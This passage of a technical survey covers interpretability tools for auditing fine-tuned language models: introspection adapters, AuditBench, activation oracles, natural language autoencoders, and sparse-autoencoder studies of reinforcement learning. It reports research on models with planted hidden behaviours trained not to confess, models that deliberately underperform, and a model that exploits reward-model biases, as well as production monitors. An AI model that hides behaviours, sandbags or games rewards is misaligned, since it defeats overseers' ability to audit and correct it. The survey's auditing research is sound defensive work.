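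In the main test, each copy had a favourite topic that it mentioned only after a secret three-digit code. After training on 4,660 copies, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topics of 100 new copies of Qwen3-4B. Asking the copies directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did not need the code to name the topic, but adapters trained to report the code failed in all 100 cases for each of five models. An adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on copies trained on news stories.

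*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) got much broader results by using a larger model and more varied behaviours, then applying DPO to favour accurate reports over invented ones. In one test, a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model reported 16 of them with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never mentioned the overall aim of scoring well with the reward model.

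The adapter's main weakness is that it makes false reports. When applied to two models that deliberately underperform, it described such behaviour in 33.0% of responses, but it also did so in 15.8% of responses from models that don't. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor should compare the frequency of reports with the rate in models known not to have the behaviour.

### Do these readings help an auditor?

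*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare such tools with careful questioning. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

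| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling: choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model wrote many varied prompts for the tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools gave it no advantage over chat alone.

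Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker anti-confession training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same anti-confession training, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points after the stronger anti-confession training. This pattern fits the narrow-training objection, because the documents were all about the hidden behaviour, while half of the example conversations were ordinary chat. But none of these tools subtracted the original model's activations, so the benchmark did not test the activation difference lens.

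Part of the problem was that the agent failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, an SAE showed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of such evidence. In other cases the evidence helped. With an SAE, the agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, although with prefilling it did so in 15.

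With an introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the lead is only about one point over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for plain-text continuation. Outside this benchmark, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, likewise found that a language model comparing two models' outputs did about as well as an SAE-based method. The activation difference lens clearly outperformed a black-box agent, but that agent had only 50 prompts and none of these questioning tools, so the lens has not yet been tested against the strongest alternatives.

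AuditBench's models are also narrow fine-tunes with deliberately planted behaviours. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 adapters that people had published for their own purposes. They measured whether each adapter had made its model safer or riskier in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, then trained introspection adapters to report these side effects.

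On new models and new categories, the best adapter identified the direction of change correctly 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common training label. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%. On new categories for models seen in training, a simple probe did slightly better on average than the adapter. The adapter can also write a report of what changed. These reports were better than the fine-tuned models' own in every setting, but they were often wrong about whether a model had become riskier.

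## Describing a tuned model's activations in words

A person still has to work out what dictionary latents, decoded tokens and directions in the weights mean. A newer kind of tool is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in ordinary sentences. Researchers train each tool on the activations of one model, so a developer who updates that model needs to know whether the tool still works or needs retraining.

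An early result from a simpler method, the tuned lens, suggests that a tool trained to read a base model's activations can still work after fine-tuning. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) improved on the logit lens by applying a learned map, $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, to a middle-layer activation before decoding it into tokens. The map helps because a middle layer may represent things differently from the last one. They trained the maps on the base model LLaMA 13B and reused them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, together with Vicuna's own output matrix. On conversations, the reused lens was as good as one trained on Vicuna. On web text, its predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of the Vicuna-trained lens.

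### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, an early layer's activation $h$ becomes

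$$h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $v$ is the activation in question. Since this rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, the oracle can also take other vectors as input, such as the difference between two models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions at the start of a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the tokens just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The activations came from three depths of the original chat models, never from fine-tuned versions.

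The oracles still recovered some of what fine-tuning had added. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These facts were only in the fine-tuned weights, not in the prompt. But the fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

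Another test used Taboo models, which are fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain. The researchers tested only narrow fine-tunes, and they expect full post-training to cause more varied changes.

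### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. Asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle might say yes because the question makes it plausible. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation $R(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error,

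$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. This training requires no labels, but it doesn't ensure that the descriptions are readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

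NLAs are scored by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU used for SAEs. All activations are first rescaled to length 1, so the squared error equals $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and its reconstruction. For example, a cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, the FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. With the summaries alone, the Claude NLAs reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

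Each NLA reads a single layer and takes a lot of compute to train. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of Claude, but did not study this carefully.

### Does an NLA need retraining after an update?

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this using the public NLAs for four instruction-tuned models. They applied each NLA, without retraining, to 20 Taboo models fine-tuned from its original model. They used ten neutral prompts, such as a sentence about a train's departure, and ten in-domain prompts that tried to extract the secret word.

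They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation. For rescaled activations, the activation shift is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\|h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{orig}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h^{\text{orig}}-\bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the original model's average activation. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning has moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations on neutral prompts typically lie from their average. The table gives the median shift and the mean change in FVE.

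| Original model | Shift, in-domain | FVE change, in-domain | Shift, neutral | FVE change, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

Three of the four NLAs worked on the tuned models with little or no loss. The Llama NLA's FVE fell by 0.31 on in-domain prompts, but it started higher, and even this NLA's worst results were comparable to the Qwen NLA's results on the original Qwen model.

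Activation shift only partly predicts these losses. Across individual activations, the correlation between shift and change in FVE was −0.74 for Llama, about −0.3 for the two Gemma models and near zero for Qwen. Gemma 3 27B had a large in-domain shift but lost almost no FVE. One likely reason is that shift measures how far an activation moved but not where. If fine-tuning moves an activation to a region that the NLA already describes well, even a large shift may not lower FVE.

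The shift also provides a rough benchmark for the drop in FVE. An NLA that missed the change completely would give the tuned activation the same description as the original. If the change is unrelated to the NLA's existing error, FVE would then fall by about as much as the shift, because the two squared errors add up. Llama's in-domain FVE fell by less than half of its shift, which suggests that the descriptions captured some of the change.

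The gains for Qwen may not reflect better descriptions. To compute FVE, Blasi Núñez and colleagues always divide reconstruction error by the original model's variance on neutral prompts, which makes scores comparable across models. But if fine-tuning makes activations more alike, they become easier to reconstruct, and FVE rises even if the NLA is no better at describing what distinguishes them.

The Qwen NLA also kept its FVE on models fine-tuned to give bad advice and on one trained with DPO for a more human tone. It became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was built from the Qwen2.5 base model rather than the instruction-tuned model that the NLA was trained on. Qwen2.5-Coder had further pre-training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then its own instruction tuning. A shared base model is therefore not enough for an NLA to transfer, but it is still unclear how much further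 training of the same chat model would make an NLA unusable. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring activation shift before reusing an NLA. They relate shift to FVE only for the Taboo models, so it is safer to measure FVE on the tuned model as well, using prompts from the area that fine-tuning targeted.

### Describing the difference between two models

An NLA that transfers can describe a tuned model's activations, but most of each description will be about the text rather than the effects of fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer the difference between the original and tuned models' activations, an input it had not been trained on.

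They first checked whether descriptions change as expected when they add and subtract activations. Within one model, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", and did the same for about 30,000 other combinations. When they read the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected answer, such as "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

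They then subtracted each original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions on 20 everyday prompts, and sampled four descriptions of each difference. These descriptions named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The method worked best at token positions before the user's prompt, in the chat template or the system prompt (a standard instruction that precedes the conversation). A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the difference at these positions is the same for every prompt. An auditor can read it without designing a prompt or having the model write anything. As with the activation difference lens, though, the fine-tuning may have left such a constant trace only because it was narrow.

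No single position worked for every model, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues advise reading several. They also advise comparing the descriptions with those for other fine-tunes. The Qwen NLA mentioned "book" in 40% of cases where the secret was a different word, so its success on the model whose secret is "book" is meaningless.

A harder test used three Qwen models trained on bad advice in one area. An agent guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from each tool's output, and its guesses were graded from 1 to 5, as in the tests of the activation difference lens. The black-box agent had no tool output but could send up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

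| Area of bad advice | Activation difference lens | Oracle | NLA | Black-box questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three readers did better than the agent limited to black-box questioning, though that agent had none of the tools that raised success rates in AuditBench. The order among the readers is less certain, because the oracle's lead over the NLA comes entirely from the finance model. Without that model, the NLA is slightly ahead, at 2.54 against 2.40. In an earlier test by Karvonen and colleagues, the oracle and the activation difference lens both averaged about 2, which means they identified the area of the bad advice. Half of the training data for the tuned models in that test was ordinary chat, which may explain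 the lower scores.

The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with a genre or format, such as a blog-style article, and to mention financial advice only in passing. The agent often mistook the repeated format for the main finding. The emphasis on format comes from the NLA's training, so further training might correct it.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried this by continuing the reinforcement learning on differences from six Taboo models, mixed with word analogies. They kept the reward for reconstruction and added a bonus whenever a description contained the secret word or the right answer to the analogy. On seven Taboo models left out of training, the Qwen NLA's average rate of naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The NLA mostly did not start naming wrong secrets, although it mentioned "snow" too often. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

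The gain for Qwen shows that an NLA can get better at reading differences. But the bonus requires knowing the training models' secrets, so this stage loses the advantage of needing no labels. The held-out models also hid the same kind of secret as the training models. After training, the Qwen NLA used fewer words about hints and concealment, which would matter to an auditor who didn't know that the model was playing a guessing game.

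### False claims and longer training

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the text that produced the activations and found that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims.

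Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by another language model. They applied it only for the last 50 training steps because applying it throughout made the descriptions vague. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss on most other tests, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected by steering. The reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text, which excludes claims about what the model is thinking, often the ones an auditor cares about.

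Longer training does not reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly. Every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming Taboo words but got worse at showing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. The reconstruction reward improved throughout. A likely explanation is that the reward favours whatever helps rebuild the activation, so the NLAs drop details that matter to an auditor but contribute little to the activation. Someone who retrains an NLA for a tuned model should therefore choose the checkpoint using tests that resemble the intended use, not FVE alone.

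The NLA's performance also depends on the layer it reads. For six Taboo words, it did better with activations from an early layer than from layer 24, on which it had been trained. An NLA that read 28 layers at once did better on these words. If a single-layer NLA doesn't describe a concept, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning left the concept alone.

### Does a description explain the activation?

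Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it is a good explanation. Suppose a tuned model declines requests about chemicals, and these requests also tend to be formal. The description "a formal request about chemicals" could lead the reconstructor to the right activation without revealing which property makes the model decline.

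Researchers can use descriptions to predict the effects of an intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then switched to "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. In another experiment, the model was told that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that made the model give odd numbers more often.

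Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but not that the description identifies the kind of state involved. The second vector might change a belief about the reward, or it might act like an added instruction. They make the same point about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. NLA descriptions mention testing less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic. We would expect this whether the activation represented a belief about being tested or only how artificial the prompt looks.

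For most questions about a tuned model, an auditor can work with this limit by treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it another way. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were a native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. They found prompts there that someone had translated into English without translating the responses, which confirmed the hypothesis regardless of what the activation itself represented.

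### Audits and production monitors

In a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known biases of reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data, while an SAE trained on similarly general text did not help. But the researchers had initialized this NLA from the tuned model's weights, which already contained knowledge of the biases. An NLA reused from the original model would lack that knowledge, so this result does not show that it would do as well.

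An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. This helped to detect passages in which the model had made something up, because signs of fabrication were present throughout the passage, but it made Taboo words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn.

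Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the shift is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

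## Finding out what reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for its results without specifying the reasoning that should produce them, so RL's effects on the model's internals are hard to predict. RL might give the model new features, or only teach it to use existing ones at better moments. Most released reasoning models went through supervised fine-tuning before RL, so comparing one with its base model shows the combined effects of both stages.

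A cleaner experiment trains two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with RL and one with supervised fine-tuning. Researchers save checkpoints during training and describe them all with one dictionary, so that a latent means the same thing in every copy and at every step. Ideally, they also train a third copy with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote itself. RL trains on the model's own text, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains on someone else's, so without the third copy, a difference between the first two could come from either the reward or the text.

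### Three models in one dictionary

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, come closest to this design, though without the third copy. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the copies to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. RL on mathematics also improved performance in most other subjects, where supervised fine-tuning often reduced it. On a set of science questions, RL raised Qwen3-4B's score from 78.5% to 89.5%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 51.8%.

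Their crosscoder reads the middle layer of the base model and both copies, and each latent has one decoder direction per model. The model attribution score is a model's share of the total size of these directions. For the RL copy it is

$$\text{MAS}_{R} = \frac{\|d^{R}\|_1}{\|d^{O}\|_1+\|d^{S}\|_1+\|d^{R}\|_1},$$

where $O$ is the original base model, $S$ the supervised copy and $R$ the RL copy. Each model scores one third on a latent that is equally strong in all of them. If the sizes are 1, 1 and 2, the model with the largest direction scores 0.5.

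Many latents scored high for the supervised copy and few for the RL copy. Two-model crosscoders, each comparing one copy with its starting model, showed the same pattern, including in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning adds many specialised features and that RL mostly adjusts shared ones.

Their training loss has the same L1 penalty that made old concepts look new in the crosscoders for chat models, and they don't use latent scaling to check for this. When Minder and colleagues used such a crosscoder to compare a reasoning model before and after more RL, 98% of the latents identified as new were not actually new. The number of latents specific to each copy is therefore unreliable. Comparing the two copies is more informative because the same penalty applies to both, and the comparison suggests that the supervised copy moved further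 from the base model. But the supervised runs also had a learning rate 50 times as high, so this comparison of two training recipes can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of taking much larger steps.

Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints per run, and listed the 50 latents most specific to the tuned copy. The supervised lists overlapped substantially from early on. The RL lists barely overlapped until near the end, which they interpret as continual reorganisation. But they point out elsewhere in the paper that latents in separately trained crosscoders don't correspond by number. Even if the numbering did line up here, a top 50 drawn from latents that barely differ will change with any small disturbance, so the turnover under RL could be noise.

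### Fifty latents and sixteen latents

To explain the gains outside mathematics, the researchers used five other tests and collected the questions that the RL copy got right and the base model got wrong. They kept the latents that had much higher values in the RL copy at the last token on all five tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the RL copies fail 14% to 46% of the collected questions. Setting them to a fixed high value in the base models led those models to answer 13% to 56% of the questions correctly.

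The problem is that they chose questions on which the RL copy starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. Because all these tests are multiple choice, a base model that switched to guessing at random would score well above 0%. The last two tests in the table were not used to choose the latents.

| Test | Options per question | Expected gain from guessing | Gain, Qwen3-4B | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B |
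|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25 | 36.3 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | 20–25 | 21.2 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 4 | 25 | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | almost always 4 | 25 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 4 | 25 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50 | 28.2 | 32.9 |

Some gains, notably on SciQ, are well above what guessing would give. But no gain exceeds that level on the last two tests, which Shi and colleagues present as evidence of a general-purpose mechanism.

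The selection also picks up chance differences between the models. On CommonsenseQA, the RL copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the base model, 76.1% against 77.6%. It lost more questions than it gained, yet the ones it gained still counted as examples of generalisation. The paper doesn't report an intervention on random latents of similar strength or the effect of its own intervention on full test scores, though either would have been a simple check. Without these checks, the experiment shows that the latents can influence answers, but not that they control generalisation.

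### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, deal with the numbering problem directly. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, pools activations from the starting model and every RL checkpoint, trains one TopK SAE per layer on the pool and then freezes it. If $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is the value of latent $f$ on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, its average over $N$ prompts and its drift over the run are

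$$\bar a_f(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0).$$

A positive drift means RL strengthened the latent. There is no supervised copy for comparison, and the main starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already gone through instruction tuning.

Over 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, most of the change was in about ten latents, and 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The latents that strengthened were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off a formula. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting phrases. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer.

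Some of this pattern probably comes from where the researchers looked. Changes accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer, and the last layer mostly encodes the next token, so an SAE there is likely to find latents for tokens such as line breaks. The researchers measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The SAE also leaves 52% of the variance unexplained, so it may miss many changes. And the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for individual latents at layer 27, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 0.060.

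The measured effect of the run depends on how one scores the answers. Strict accuracy uses the same rule as the reward, which required the right number inside an answer tag or a box. Lenient accuracy accepts the right number in any form, and the tag rate counts answers in the required format, right or wrong. On one problem, the starting model correctly arrived at 7 but left out the tag, so only lenient scoring counted its answer as correct. After RL, the model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag.

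Du and colleagues then steered the starting model with the directions of the strengthened latents, without any further training.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering recovered all of the gain in strict accuracy and slightly more. The abstract gives about 80%, which doesn't follow from these figures. Random directions had no comparable effect. But the figures are consistent with a test of 120 problems, on which RL would have added only four correct answers under lenient scoring and steering seven. Differences that small could easily be chance. Steering reproduced the habit of putting the answer in the wrapper, so this result is little evidence about whether RL improves reasoning.

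### Were the solutions already there?

In a second experiment, which addresses reasoning more directly, Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL when always choosing its most probable next token, but got right after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model from before RL, and it solved all 29 at least once. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time, and at least one of 16 was right 91% of the time.

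RL therefore made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. However, the problems were fairly easy for the model, and we would expect RL with an all-or-nothing reward to work when the model starts with a one-in-four chance of success. We can't conclude from this experiment what RL does on problems that the starting model almost never solves.

Worked examples in the prompt can substitute for some of the training. They raised a starting model's score on the school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RL. On harder competition problems, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting accounts for almost all of the gain on the school problems and about a third of it on the competition problems.

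RL also seems to have affected the arithmetic itself. Du and colleagues identified a small set of latents whose removal lowered the RL model's lenient accuracy on the school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting latents changed it by less than one point. During an answer, these arithmetic latents faded in the starting model but stayed active after RL. This is a form of feature drift in which existing directions stay active for longer. Holding the latents at a fixed value in the starting model recovered only 6 of about 34 points, so the benefit seems to depend on the computation that keeps them active at the right times.

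When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the starting model, and the tag rate reached 98.3%. If the test again had 120 problems, the accuracy gain amounts to 13 more correct answers. Most of the change in formatting came much earlier, so researchers who stop training after a few hundred steps may see little besides that change.

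Du and colleagues do not settle whether RL can create a new feature. They announce a synthetic benchmark to test this, with target features known in advance, but report no results for it.

### A game with known concepts

Researchers can list the concepts relevant to tic-tac-toe beforehand. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play the game. They tried supervised fine-tuning as a baseline, but those models just repeated the prompt, so this study doesn't provide a comparison of the two methods either.

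Formatting doesn't explain the improvement. Even when forced to use the required answer template, the original models chose the best move in only 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, compared with 27% to 76% after RL. Yet RL didn't increase the information that probes could decode from the middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal were already perfectly decodable before RL. The strategic situation and the board's symmetry class were harder to decode, and their scores changed by at most 0.005.

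Nagar and Tan argue that RL changed which concepts dominate the representation. They applied SAEs and plotted the results with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. They then measured how well each concept separated the boards along the plot's main axis. At layer 12, separation by turn fell to about a seventeenth of its original value, while separation by stage of the game rose 8.5-fold. t-SNE axes have no fixed meaning, so the probes are the stronger evidence.

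They also patched activations between 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, replacing the activation at the answer position with the one from the other board made the model choose that board's best move in 66 pairs. The model chose that move in 10 pairs without patching and in 12 with an activation from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. The decision therefore reaches the answer position only late in the network. In the middle layers, the relevant information might still be at other tokens, which this test didn't patch. Since the probes read only the last token of the prompt, they would miss anything that appears while the model writes out its reasoning.

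### Backtracking, and knowing when to use it

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try another approach, typically after a word like "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model was trained by distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning in which a model imitates a stronger one, rather than by RL.

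Researchers ran the base model on the tuned model's reasoning and computed its average activation 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the reasoning backtracked, or changed approach. They then subtracted the base model's overall average activation to get a direction. Adding this direction to the tuned model's activations made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often, and worked about as well as a direction computed from the tuned model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack.

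The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and fine-tuning trained the later layers to respond to it. It is unclear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the score of words like "wait", it is active across much of the text, and it works poorly as a probe for backtracking. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking.

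In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with RL. They trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 15 latents in the versions they used, on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's answers. Each latent served as a category of reasoning step, and for each category they trained a steering vector in the base model.

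To generate an answer, they ran both models side by side. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, they used the SAE to pick a category from the reasoning model's activation, then steered the base model with the matching vector, at a strength set by a small network. With the RL-trained models, steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics and the share of the gap that steering closed for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

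| Training of the reasoning model | Base | Base, steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed | Gap closed, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| Distillation only | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

Across all sizes and tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models and 11% for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps.

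Their controls are good. With randomly chosen categories, the share fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two RL-trained models they tested, and random vectors made the base model worse. The 32B comparison is also close to fair, because the reasoning models reach similar accuracy. But the steered model gets a lot of help, because the reasoning model shows where its next token would differ, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce its choices at such points. The base model's low score may also have causes other than weak reasoning, since the 7B base model scored slightly higher than the 32B one. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the poor result for distilled models could mean that distillation changed more, or only that their vectors failed to capture what it changed.

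Many reasoning models get both distillation and RL, and the mixed model behaved like the distilled ones. So even if a reasoning model's last training stage was RL, it would be risky to assume that the model learned only better timing.

### How many weights change

RL also seems to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after RL, counting DPO and similar methods as RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights through more than 8,000 steps of RL. When the researchers repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models.

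The changed weights were spread over almost every matrix, and the changes were close to full rank, which makes them very different from a low-rank adapter. A method that examines only the largest directions of change could therefore miss something, though it may not miss much that matters. Hu and colleagues describe work in which the top directions of the update accounted for nearly all of the gain in reasoning.

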